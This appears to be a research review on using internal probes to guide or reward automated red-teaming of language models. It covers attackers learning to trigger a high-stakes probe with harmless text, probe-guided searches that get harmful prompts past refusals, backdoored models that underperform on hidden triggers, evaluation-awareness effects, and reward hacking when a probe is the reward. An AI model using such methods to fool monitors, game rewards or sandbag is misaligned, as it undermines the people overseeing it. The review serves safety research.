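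A single direction can also contain some parts that affect the output and others that barely do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction of a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into latents. They ranked the latents by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared on both lists. They then removed groups of latents from the activations while the model, instructed to deceive, judged factual statements.

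Removing latents on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The probe-only latents moved the probe's reading more, by 24% against 5%. They are much like h₂ in the two-number example, because an attacker that activates them raises the score a lot while changing behaviour little. But removing the whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so a direction can pass a causal test and still leave room for probe-only hits. The experiment covers one model at one layer.

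*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether a model would answer correctly, and tests seven ways of choosing a direction or trained adjustment to make it answer correctly more often. None worked consistently on new questions, though the evaluations were small. One adjustment raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

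All these experiments change the activations directly, whereas an attacker can only change the text, which moves many activations at once. A direction with no effect on the output can still predict failures if the texts that raise it also tend to raise whatever causes them. The probe becomes misleading when a search finds texts that raise its score without raising that cause.

### Inputs unlike the training data

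A search can also move activations into regions where nobody has tested the probe. Even a small edit can change an activation considerably. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts and compared the effects on a model's activations and replies. In three families of models, a typo turned the activation vector at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average. For comparison, the vectors the Llama model computed at the end of different prompts were about 35° apart. When asked for the capital of "Crance", the Llama model still answered "Paris", although the activation that a probe would read had turned by 44°.

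Researchers trained a linear probe on about 168,000 messages from 29 datasets to detect malicious prompts from the activation at the end of the user's message. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before editing and 85.4% after an average of 3.3 character edits per message. A judge model rated between 82% and 96% of the replies to edited prompts as equivalent to the replies to the original prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

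These errors mostly lower scores, so they are missed detections rather than probe-only hits. They show that a score can shift a lot while behaviour hardly changes, but they don't show that typos would help an attacker raise it. The effect of a typo fades within about ten tokens, and probes that combined readings from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

In a conversation, the drift can build up over several turns. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and measured a margin, which is the sum over questions of

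score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual. The researchers had found that a simple version of the probe reversed when the user announced an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe follow the facts rather than the expected reply.

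The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it played a character who taught about chakras and finally claimed to be a god. The margin turned negative for questions on the topic of each conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Replaying a script the model hadn't written had a similar effect.

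However, the model's answers also changed. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions. These cases are therefore poor examples of a probe score changing while the behaviour stays the same.

Lampinen and colleagues give a better example in a follow-up, where they added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user said this had been an evaluation, and the model's scripted reply criticised its earlier answers. The probe's margin on general questions shrank, but the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly, about as many as before. The researchers had not expected this and suggest the model may have become less confident. This is a single conversation, and the probe measured factuality rather than a failure that testers were looking for.

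In a twelve-turn audit, the same score may therefore indicate different things at the start and the end. The effect of adding a direction to the activations can also change during a conversation. One direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions in an empty conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. The shifts were small in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and stronger in the larger ones. They were also much weaker after stories that the user had clearly requested as fiction. A factuality probe might therefore be more reliable on the car-dealer story than the deception probes that misfire on fiction.

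### What selection does to an imperfect score

Each of these causes weakens the link between the score and the target's propensity to fail. How much harm this does depends on how strongly the attacker selects for the score. Suppose score and propensity are both normally distributed, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is ρ, the expected propensity of an input with score s is

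E[propensity | score = s] = ρ·s

If probe score and propensity have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 random candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected propensity is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Other factors account for the other half of its above-average score.

The best score among 10,000 candidates is about 3.85. If the correlation were still 0.5, the top-scoring candidate's expected propensity would rise to about 1.9. But a search that large may have to draw on stranger texts, for which the probe predicts propensity less well. If the correlation among them is only 0.1, the top scorer's expected propensity is about 0.4, well below that of the top scorer among 100 ordinary candidates. The table also gives the chance that the top scorer is a real failure, assuming that a failure requires a propensity above 3, which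 about 0.13% of random inputs have.

| Candidates | Correlation | Best score | Expected propensity of the winner | Chance that it is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | about 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.85 | 1.9 | about 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.85 | 0.4 | about 0.4% |

With a correlation of 0.5, selection makes a failure far more likely, although most of the selected candidates are still not failures. With a correlation of 0.1, the attacker reports a much higher score than in the search through 100 candidates but is about six times less likely to have found a failure. The drop to 0.1 is an assumption, and how fast the correlation falls will vary with the probe and the search. A tester who sees only the scores can't tell the last two rows apart.

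These are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. People commonly distinguish four kinds. The gap between 2.5 and 1.25 is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. The collapse at a correlation of 0.1 is *extremal* Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values. An attacker who raises the score by adding talk of swindling, which often accompanies lies but doesn't cause them, produces *causal* Goodhart. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone who exploits the measure for their own purpose, such as an attacker told to fool the probe.

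### When failures are rare

Most of the inputs a probe flags can be harmless even if none were chosen to fool it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs cause real failures, and a probe detects 90% of those and falsely flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 harmless inputs, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged inputs cause real failures. To raise that share to half at the same failure and detection rates, testers would need to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%.

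A search can make this worse by changing which inputs the probe sees. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a particular mix of inputs, and such rates can vary widely. Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms on at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but on between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. If an attacker moved all 10,000 inputs towards alarming language, so that the false-alarm rate rose to 35% while the other figures stayed the same, the probe would flag 3,465 harmless inputs along with the 90 real failures. Real failures would then make up 2.5% of the flagged inputs, and the attacker's average score would have gone up.

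## How often do attackers move the probe and nothing else?

A direct answer would be the percentage of an attacker's finds that are probe-only hits, meaning inputs that move the probe without causing real behavioural failures. To measure it, testers would let the attacker search against a frozen target, with a probe score as its only reward. They would then sample the target's replies to each input the attacker reports as a find and to a matched baseline, and have a judge count the failures in both.

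Two rates determine that share. Let c be the chance that one of the attacker's attempts is a confirmed hit, and f the chance that it is a probe-only hit. Then

share of probe-only hits = f / (c + f)

If one attempt in a thousand makes the chatbot from the car-dealer example lie more often, and one in a hundred raises the probe score without affecting its lying, about 91% of the hits are probe-only. If one attempt in five made it lie more often and the rate of probe-only hits stayed at one in a hundred, the probe-only share would be about 5%.

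A poor probe gives false alarms on almost any text, so a high share of false alarms among the attacker's high-scoring inputs would not prove that the attacker is gaming the probe. Testers would need to compare that share with the share for an attacker that ignores the score. The difference would show how much pursuing the score increases the share. They would also need to repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger searches, since a stronger search can reach stranger texts.

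No published study appears to report what share of successful attacks move the probe without causing the behaviour. Jao and Lampinen ran a loop that could have produced this figure, but they did not publish how many of the highly ranked conversations lacked the behaviour. Liu and colleagues found false wins, but their reward was based on outputs rather than a probe.

### A probe, a frozen target and a judge

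Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) have the closest design, in *Refusal Before Decoding*. Their probe predicts whether a frozen target model will refuse a prompt. They used it to guide a search for prompts that get harmful requests past the target's refusals, and a judge read the replies. They report the share of 100 requests for which the search succeeded. Each search stopped at its first success, so a request counts as a success no matter how many prompts scored well on the probe but failed before that.

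In one relevant check, they reversed the search on the two smaller targets so that it favoured the prompts the probe rated most likely to be refused. The success rate changed by no more than 7 percentage points for any probe. The score therefore contributed little to the attack's success on those targets, and prompts with good scores may have worked hardly better than prompts with bad ones.

The researchers didn't run the reversed search on the largest target, which has 27 billion parameters. On that target, using probes that read the first layer led to success on about 30% of requests, compared with 73% to 82% for probes that read deeper layers, even though accuracy on test data was similar across the layers. Perhaps the search found many prompts that satisfied the first-layer probes but that the target still refused. Confirming this would require the scores and outcomes of the failed prompts.

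Three other studies each measured a different part of the problem.

### An attacker rewarded for false alarms

Blandfort and Graham measured how often attackers could deliberately trigger a high-stakes probe with harmless text. In each run, the attacker wrote five conversations per round for 20 rounds, with brief feedback on each but no access to activations or gradients.

A conversation counted as a false alarm if the probe scored it above 0.5 and the judge, a chat version of GPT-5, classified it as one that a human would clearly see as low-stakes. The probe read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and had an AUC of 0.91 on datasets outside its training data, which is good by the usual standard.

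The table gives the share of each attacker's conversations that were false alarms.

| Attacker | First round | Rounds 11–20 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 88.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 21.6% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 7.3% | 6.2% |

Each first-round figure probably comes from about 25 conversations (five runs of five), so GPT-5's 20% success rate without feedback would be five conversations. GPT-5 was the strongest attacker, and its rise to 88% with feedback is still far too large to be noise. The other three attackers improved much less with the same kind of feedback.

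These are percentages of conversations, not of separate weaknesses. Blandfort and Graham found that attackers tended to settle on a strategy within the first three rounds and then stick to it, so one weakness can account for most of the conversations in a run. One of GPT-5's patterns combined a high-stakes subject and alarming terms with a note that the scenario was an exercise. In one example, the user asks for a fictional briefing by the Treasury and the central bank on a funding crisis, for a class simulation.

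A deception probe makes the same kind of error when it fires on a story about a crooked dealer. The error matters for ordinary red-teaming because attackers looking for real failures often invent dramatic scenarios, some of which will resemble GPT-5's briefing.

The judge's labels add some uncertainty, because Blandfort and Graham checked only a few by hand and disagreed with some of those. For example, the judge rated a user's trouble changing the mailing address on an investment account as high-stakes, an error that hides a false alarm. Other labels may have made correct probe readings look like false alarms. Gemma's best pattern involved people caught cheating in hobby clubs, such as a wargamer who has altered a model and now faces an inspection. The judge rated this low-stakes, but the researchers accept that it could feel high-stakes to the person involved.

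When Blandfort and Graham asked for the opposite error, high-stakes conversations that the probe misses, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time.

#### What happens when the attacker has less freedom

An attacker in a real audit is looking for a particular behaviour in a particular setting, so it can't write about anything it likes. A second experiment comes closer to this by requiring each conversation to fit one of five scenarios. To save money, Blandfort and Graham ran it on a different probe, which read the smaller model Qwen3-8B and had an AUC of 0.85. The right comparison is therefore with GPT-5's unrestricted result on that probe (67.6% false alarms), not the 75.6% above.

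With the scenario requirement, GPT-5's average false-alarm rate fell by at least half, to 31.8% of conversations. A second table in the paper gives 27.9% for what appears to be the same test. The other attackers' averages fell to between 1% and 8%.

The results for single scenarios range from 59%, where the user is attempting something illegal or unethical, to 3%, where a misaligned AI agent talks to an employee of the company that deployed it. Each result comes from one run, and runs can differ a lot. On one task, the same attacker succeeded 78% of the time in one run and never in two others.

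The 3% may also reflect the scenario more than the probe. It is hard to write a clearly low-stakes conversation between an employee and a misaligned agent, so the attacker may have failed because the judge rejected its conversations. In that case, the rate would be 3% even if the probe had fired on every conversation.

Blandfort and Graham also expect the attacker's task to be harder if the target writes its own replies instead of the attacker writing both sides, but they did not test this restriction.

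That is a reason to expect a lower f in probe-guided red-teaming than in this study, but f could still be high enough for most finds to be probe-only. If GPT-5's first-round rate of 20% fell by a factor of twenty, f would be 1%, the value that made 91% of finds probe-only in the example with one real failure per thousand attempts. The study provides no estimate of c because it had no target behaviour to check.

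### Searching token by token

A prompted attacker can only write what it thinks of. ContextBench (Graham et al.) instead used gradients to push internal scores much further. It selected 205 SAE latents from two open models and searched for short texts that activated each one as strongly as possible.

The researchers tested Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, which swaps one token at a time, and two variants designed to keep the text readable. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the best candidates every 50 steps. In the other, a second language model periodically replaces most of the text but keeps the tokens that contribute most to the latent. The researchers then compared only texts that were about as predictable as human writing.

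Their benchmark for each latent was the texts in a large corpus that activate it most. The three methods beat these natural examples on 95% to 97% of latents, in results that appear to cover 102 of the latents. On average, their texts reached 3.1 to 3.8 times the reference activation from the corpus. GPT-4o alone, given the natural examples and a description of the latent, beat them on only 17% of latents.

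A tester who calibrated a threshold on ordinary text would have no data about inputs that score three times as high as anything in the corpus.

The way the score combined values across tokens made a large difference. The searches above maximised the latent's highest value at any single token. When Graham and colleagues maximised the average over the whole text instead, the three methods beat the natural examples on only 50% to 67% of latents. Strongly activating a latent at one token is probably easier than activating it throughout a text.

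Graham and colleagues measured the activation of these latents but did not check whether the models behaved differently, so their results show only how far a search can move a score.

#### When one reading moves and another stays put

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added just one token in a text, which switched on or off over 60% of the SAE latents they had selected. However, the latents that the original text activated least almost never came on.

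The researchers also trained linear probes directly on the models' activations to recognise broad properties of a text, such as whether it was harmful or had a positive tone. Across three models and four datasets, the share of texts these probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the edits. The edits changed the latents a lot but left most of the information about the text's meaning in the activations.

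That is what one would expect to see inside the model during a probe-only hit. To check behaviour, however, the researchers only read some of the models' summaries of the edited texts, which rarely reflected the changed token. The comparison also doesn't show that probes are harder to move than latents, because the search targeted only the latents.

#### Models with planted failures

ContextBench does measure behaviour in another set of tasks, which use models that researchers had trained to misbehave whenever the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Some answer science questions wrongly when given a password, such as "flower" or "lovely blooming flower". In the first test, the search maximised the probability of the output tokens that mark the failure, such as a wrong answer, without using a probe.

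The search recovered one-token passwords in 5.1% of cases and never recovered longer ones. It changes one token at a time, and a partly correct password scores no better than a wrong one, so it has no guidance until the whole password is in place. It also failed on a model whose trigger was any text suggesting that an audit was under way. When Graham and colleagues mixed the search's texts with real triggers and asked GPT-4o to find the odd one out, it succeeded every time.

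Some of the texts produced wrong answers without the trigger. In one case, the search placed an unfinished question about diseases before the real one, which confused the model. In others, it gave the model a different task, such as listing the letters of the alphabet. A judge that only marks the answers would count these as failures, although the planted underperformance did not cause them. The testers therefore have to tell the judge which failure they are looking for.

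The search did far better when it followed the probe for the audit trigger, finding the planted underperformance in nearly 100% of cases. This is the clearest case among these experiments of an internal score leading a search to a real failure.

It is also close to the best possible case, because the probe's training examples contained the trigger itself, so raising the score meant strengthening the cause of the failure. With a probe like this, f could be close to zero.

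However, the 0% is the share of texts that passed for real triggers, while the figure of nearly 100% is for wrong answers, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gain over the output-based search. On the password models, some texts from the output-based search caused some underperformance even though they didn't contain the password.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports mixed results from a similar search for text that moves a model's activations in a direction already known to steer its behaviour. For a direction that makes the model write in German, the text had almost exactly the same effect as steering. For a direction that suppresses refusals, the text often stopped the model from using its standard refusal phrases, but less often made it comply.

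So text can move activations towards a direction with a known causal effect and still change the wording of a reply more than its substance. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases would have recorded a higher success rate than one that assessed the whole reply.

#### A count of shortcuts

Graham and colleagues also counted by hand how often their search took shortcuts, though in a task without a probe. For each item, the search may rewrite one sentence of a short story to make a model predict a different word at the end. In one story, experts judge a politician's healthcare plan, and the search has to make "rash" more likely than "sound". It wrote a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which made the model predict "rash" in the sense of the skin condition.

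The researchers inspected 20 stories for each method. Their appendix gives the following counts.

| Search method | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning of the word | Reversed the sense with a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with rewriting by GPT-4o | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient (no penalty for unnatural text) | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

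Up to half of the texts from the two plain searches contained one of these shortcuts. Having GPT-4o rewrite the texts seems to help, although 20 stories are too few to be sure how much. The shortcuts show that a token-level search often finds the easiest way to a high score, even when the score comes from the model's output. They don't count as probe-only hits, because a shortcut could still change the model's prediction.

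Testers can easily block the most common shortcut by discarding any text that contains the target word. Filtering is harder when the target is a probe score, because even if testers banned "swindle" from the conversation about the car, many other words might move the activations in the same direction.

### Choosing rewrites by probe score

The third study, *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), measured a probe score and behaviour on the same inputs to find out whether models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test. It used a linear probe from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which had trained probes on contrasting prompts to distinguish tests from real use. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, and here a higher score means the prompt looks more like real use.

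The researchers started with 371 role-play prompts that give a character a reason to deceive someone. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions that sounded more natural, and the researchers selected the one with the highest probe score, or kept the original if none beat it. They then gave the original and selected prompts to six models, and judge models labelled each reply as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

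Picking the best of seven rewrites is weak selection compared with a token-level search. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of seven is on average about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. The researchers tried different numbers of rewrites and found that the gain levelled off at around seven.

The rewrites raised the share of prompts above the probe's threshold only from 14.8% to 26.4%, so almost three quarters still looked more like tests to the probe. Random changes to the sentences gave 15.1%, so not just any edit works. This comparison doesn't show how much choosing rewrites with the probe contributed, because Claude was also told to make every rewrite shorter and more conversational. Testing one randomly chosen rewrite per prompt would have separated the two effects.

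Behaviour changed far more than the score in most of the models.

| Model | Deceptive replies before | Deceptive replies after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 | 204 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 | 204 | −35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 205 | 97 | −29.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 234 | 147 | −23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 342 | 258 | −22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 291 | 281 | −2.7 |

The change in GPT-OSS-20B is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 3.3. Two features of the experiment rule out reading this row as a probe-only hit and the Llama row as a confirmed hit from the same inputs. The rows resemble that pattern, except that the behaviour became less common in GPT-OSS-20B instead of more.

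#### Whose activations moved

The probe read only Llama's activations. Nobody measured what the rewrites did inside GPT-OSS-20B, so its internal representation of being tested may not have changed. A probe-only hit requires a change in the target model's own probe score, and the study has that score for only one of its six models, Llama.

The study's summary measure has the same limitation. Xiong and colleagues call it awareness elasticity and define it as

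AE = (average weight of the changes between labels) / 0.3

A reply that changes from deceptive to honest or to a refusal gets a weight of 1, a reply that becomes deceptive gets −1, and other changes get 0.5 or −0.5. Each model's result is then divided by 0.3, the relative rise in Llama's average probe score, to give its elasticity. Llama's elasticity is 1.29 and GPT-OSS-20B's is 0.09. Because the divisor is the same for every model, elasticity only rescales the change in behaviour. It can't distinguish a model whose activations moved without affecting its behaviour from one whose activations stayed the same.

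#### A different question for the target

Many of the rewrites also changed what the prompt asked for. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame. When the manager asked what had happened, Claude Opus 4.1 blamed technical problems. In the rewrite, a user described the same situation in the first person and asked what to tell the manager, and Claude advised the user to be honest.

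The judge models marked the first reply as deceptive and the second as honest, but the replies answer different requests. In the first, the model plays a liar because the prompt told it to, while in the second it advises someone who is thinking of lying. A model could give these two replies whether it treated both prompts as tests or both as real.

This was systematic, because Claude was instructed to rewrite any question as one that the narrator asks directly, such as "what should I say when...?" All seven candidates for a prompt would therefore tend to share the new format, whatever their probe scores. The researchers checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that they kept the original intent, but a request can keep its subject and purpose while the model's role in it changes.

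Xiong and colleagues looked for a link between score and behaviour by grouping the prompts by how much the rewrite had raised the score. The larger models more often switched from a deceptive reply to an honest one or a refusal on prompts with bigger gains. This is consistent with the score tracking something that affects behaviour, but the same pattern would also appear if the largest gains came from the rewrites that moved furthest from role-play towards a request for advice.

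The link also appeared in Gemini and Claude, although the probe never read their activations. For those models, the score can only have measured the text. Llama's internal state may still have affected its replies, but this result makes a simpler explanation, based on the wording, more plausible.

The seven rewrites could have provided a better test if the researchers had given Llama both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rewrite of each prompt. Both would usually have been requests for advice, so a difference in deception between them would have been much easier to attribute to whatever the probe measures. A large gap in score with no difference in deception would have been evidence of probe-only changes. The random edits could also have served as a comparison, but the published results give only their probe scores.

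### Comparing the results

The percentages from these studies measure different things, so they don't add up to an estimate of the missing share.

| Study | Objective | Strength of the search | Was behaviour measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and Graham | False alarms from a high-stakes probe | 20 rounds of five conversations, with feedback | No, the judge rated the stakes of each conversation | GPT-5: 20% in the first round, 88% in the second half, 75.6% overall. Other attackers: 6% to 18% overall |
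| Graham and colleagues, SAE latents | Highest activation of one latent | 150 steps of token-level search from three starting texts | No | Beat the strongest natural examples on 95% to 97% of latents |
| Graham and colleagues, output tokens | Probability of tokens that mark the planted failure | 50 steps of token-level search, with many restarts | Yes, along with recovery of the trigger | Recovered one-token triggers in 5.1% of cases and longer ones never |
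| Graham and colleagues, probe direction | Score of a probe trained on examples of the trigger | Token-level search | Yes | Planted underperformance in nearly 100% of cases |
| Xiong and colleagues | Score of a probe for how much a prompt looks like real use | Best of seven rewrites | Yes, in six models, but the probe read only one of them | Prompts above the threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Deception fell by 39.1 points in Llama 3.3 70B and by 2.7, not significant, in GPT-OSS-20B |

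## What does reinforcement learning do with an imperfect probe reward, and can the reward be repaired?

The attackers in these studies had fixed weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so an attacker rewarded with a probe score can learn the probe's errors and exploit them on every later goal.

### How a small bonus can take over the training

Training reinforces each attack according to its advantage. In the group-relative updates that Liu and colleagues used, the advantage is the attack's reward minus its group's mean reward, all divided by s + 0.1, where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The best-known method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides by s alone, which makes the advantages much larger in magnitude when the group's rewards are close together.

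Suppose testers set the reward to judge + 0.1 × probe, hoping the small weight on the probe will keep the judge's score dominant. The attacker writes four attacks on one goal, and all fail.

| Attack | Judge | Probe | Reward | Advantage, dividing by s | Advantage, dividing by s + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.78 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.47 | −0.11 |
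| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | +1.72 | +0.42 |

If attack 4 is the car-dealer story, the update strongly reinforces it even though it caused no lie. If the judge were the only source of reward and one of the four attacks caused a real failure, that attack's advantage would be 1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces the story almost exactly as much as it would reinforce an attack that caused a real failure.

Lowering the weight doesn't help, because it shrinks the attack's lead and s by the same factor. With a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.1, attack 4 would still have an advantage of 1.72.

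The added 0.1 breaks this symmetry, giving attack 4 an advantage of 0.42 at a weight of 0.1 and only 0.05 at a weight of 0.01. Liu and colleagues also discard any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001, which in this example would happen below a weight of about 0.003. But at a weight of 0.1, attack 4 still gets about 30% of the advantage that a real find would get (1.41), although its lead over the group's mean reward is only 7% as large.

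Researchers have seen the same effect with rewards that don't involve probes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that, after division by s, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In a diagnostic test, training improved faster and reached higher rewards without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. When the responses in a group hardly differ in quality, dividing by s magnifies the noise. Removing the division helped with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference in maths, where the reward was 1 or 0.

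In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films and books. If the reward is the share of Reddit users who suggested a title, a title suggested by one user in 40 can earn the same advantage as one suggested by all 40. One run with this kind of reward became unstable, but a run on another model, with list length controlled, trained normally. The researchers therefore regard the instability as a worst case.

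There is also an argument for dividing. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, says that emphasising differences within a group preserves the training signal when rewards are sparse. Testers would want a probe in that same situation. Magnifying the probe's small differences is useful if they reflect how close each attack came to a failure, but harmful if they reflect how much each attack talks about swindlers.

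Even without the division, when failures are rare, most of the training would still push the attacker towards high probe scores rather than towards attacks the judge marks as successful. Suppose one attack in a thousand causes a failure, so that about one group of four in 250 contains a success. Without the division, that success has an advantage of about 0.75. If the other 249 groups all look like the one in the table, their top attacks have an advantage of 0.055 each, which adds up to nearly 14.

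### What a red-team reward has to measure

Liu and colleagues set three requirements for the reward in red-teaming:

- *Informativeness*: the reward distinguishes stronger attacks from weaker ones.
- *Reward validity*: it reflects a verified outcome instead of a flaw in the evaluation.
- *Goal integrity*: the attacker gets credit only for achieving the goal it was given.

Their rewards come from judges and detectors that read text, so their results apply to probes only by analogy. A judge that correctly gives every attack a 0 meets the last two requirements but fails the first. Adding a probe score makes the reward more informative but may make it less valid.

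In one of their tasks, the attacker has to include a particular piece of personal information, such as a name or a phone number, in a text without a detector noticing it. The less confident the detector is, the higher the reward. The easiest way to get a high reward would be to leave the information out or change a digit, so the attacker gets no reward unless the exact value appears in the text.

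Exact matching also rejects legitimate disguises, such as a name written in unusual Unicode letters, so Liu and colleagues compared more flexible checkers on 800 texts from the attacker. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on texts that contain the value and on texts that don't. Jev, a commercial model for making decisions, scored 97.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 96.8%, and a checker that rendered the text as an image and transcribed it 88.0%.

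An older language-model checker scored 87.8% and wrongly accepted 13.5% of the texts that lacked the value, compared with 2.5% for Jev. An attacker trained against the older checker would have had many more chances to earn a reward for texts that lacked the value. On 1,200 examples adapted from a public dataset, Jev and Opus both scored about 98%.

Liu and colleagues found their false wins in attacks on the system's conversation policies, where Opus was the judge. They looked for wins in which Opus's written explanation seemed to describe a different failure from the one the attacker was supposed to cause. One of the researchers reviewed 274 of these and concluded that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. In their example, an attacker asked to obtain a cake recipe gets credit because the target reveals someone's email address.

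Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins (81.4%). However, on a broader set of recorded attacks, it accepted only 66.5% of the breaks Opus had credited. Some of the breaks it rejected may be further errors by Opus, but others may be real finds that a stricter judge would reject. Another model, Laya, was trained on Opus's labels and agreed with Opus in 92.3% of cases. Laya would also have learned any systematic mistakes in those labels, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it on the false wins.

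The 274 cases don't show how common false wins are, because the researchers selected them for looking suspicious. No one retrained the attacker with a better judge to see whether its attacks improved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on defences, also reports that an attacker exploited its scoring function, and the study's researchers checked all their attacks by hand.

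Errors of this kind may be harder to find in a probe because it gives only a number, whereas Opus's explanations led the reviewers to the false wins. Testers would have to read the target's replies to learn that a deception probe had fired on an honest answer about a crooked dealer.

### A good selector that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, used the same probe to select answers and to reward them. A model with half a billion parameters played Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and a short program checked its answers. The probe read the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it answered, and predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98.

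The probe worked well as a selector. The model's first attempt was correct on 54.9% of problems. When the model made 16 attempts and the probe selected one, the selected attempt was correct on 67.0% of problems.

The researchers then used the probe's score as the only reward in reinforcement learning. They trained the weights of the model playing the game, so the setup differs from an attacker facing a frozen target. One run started from a model that had already trained with the checking program, and the other from a model that had only learned to imitate worked examples.

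| Training step | Already trained: probe score | Already trained: share correct | Imitation only: probe score | Imitation only: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

In the first run, accuracy held up for a while and then collapsed while the probe score kept climbing. Anyone watching only the probe would have thought training was going well. A brief check at step 20 would also have missed the problem.

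Much of the failure came from the probe rewarding writing style. It had partly learned to recognise neatly organised reasoning, because correct answers in its training data tended to have it. The researchers counted seven stock features, including "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the answer. After the second run, every response had at least three of them, compared with 15% of responses from the model trained with the checking program. The correlation between these features and correctness fell from 0.32 in that model to 0.03 in the one trained on the probe.

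A red-team attacker could do the same to a frozen target, because this exploit works through the text. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiments, training also appears to have changed what the probe's direction does inside the model, which could not happen in a frozen target. Before the model was trained on the probe, adding the probe's direction to its activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. After the first run, adding the probe's direction gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than adding a random one in a small test.

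The failure also occurred without dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. The training method, RLOO, only subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The experiments didn't include GRPO, which does divide by the spread, so it is unknown whether the division would have made the collapse faster.

An imperfect reward does less damage if its errors follow no pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model while a monitor penalised it for reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors worked at least as well as real probes and judges whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. This is because a model can learn which style of writing a probe misjudges, but can't learn to produce random errors. Here too, the researchers trained the weights of the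 monitored model.

Training on internal signals can work. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty based on a model's activations suppressed reward hacking in a version of Countdown. The model could earn the full reward by opening a forbidden file, but it could earn just as much legitimately by learning that the target was always the lowest number in a given range. This may have made it easier to stop hacking than to hide the hacking from the penalty. An attacker looking for very rare failures has no equally easy legitimate option, because causing a failure is much harder than raising the probe score.

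### Adding or multiplying the two scores

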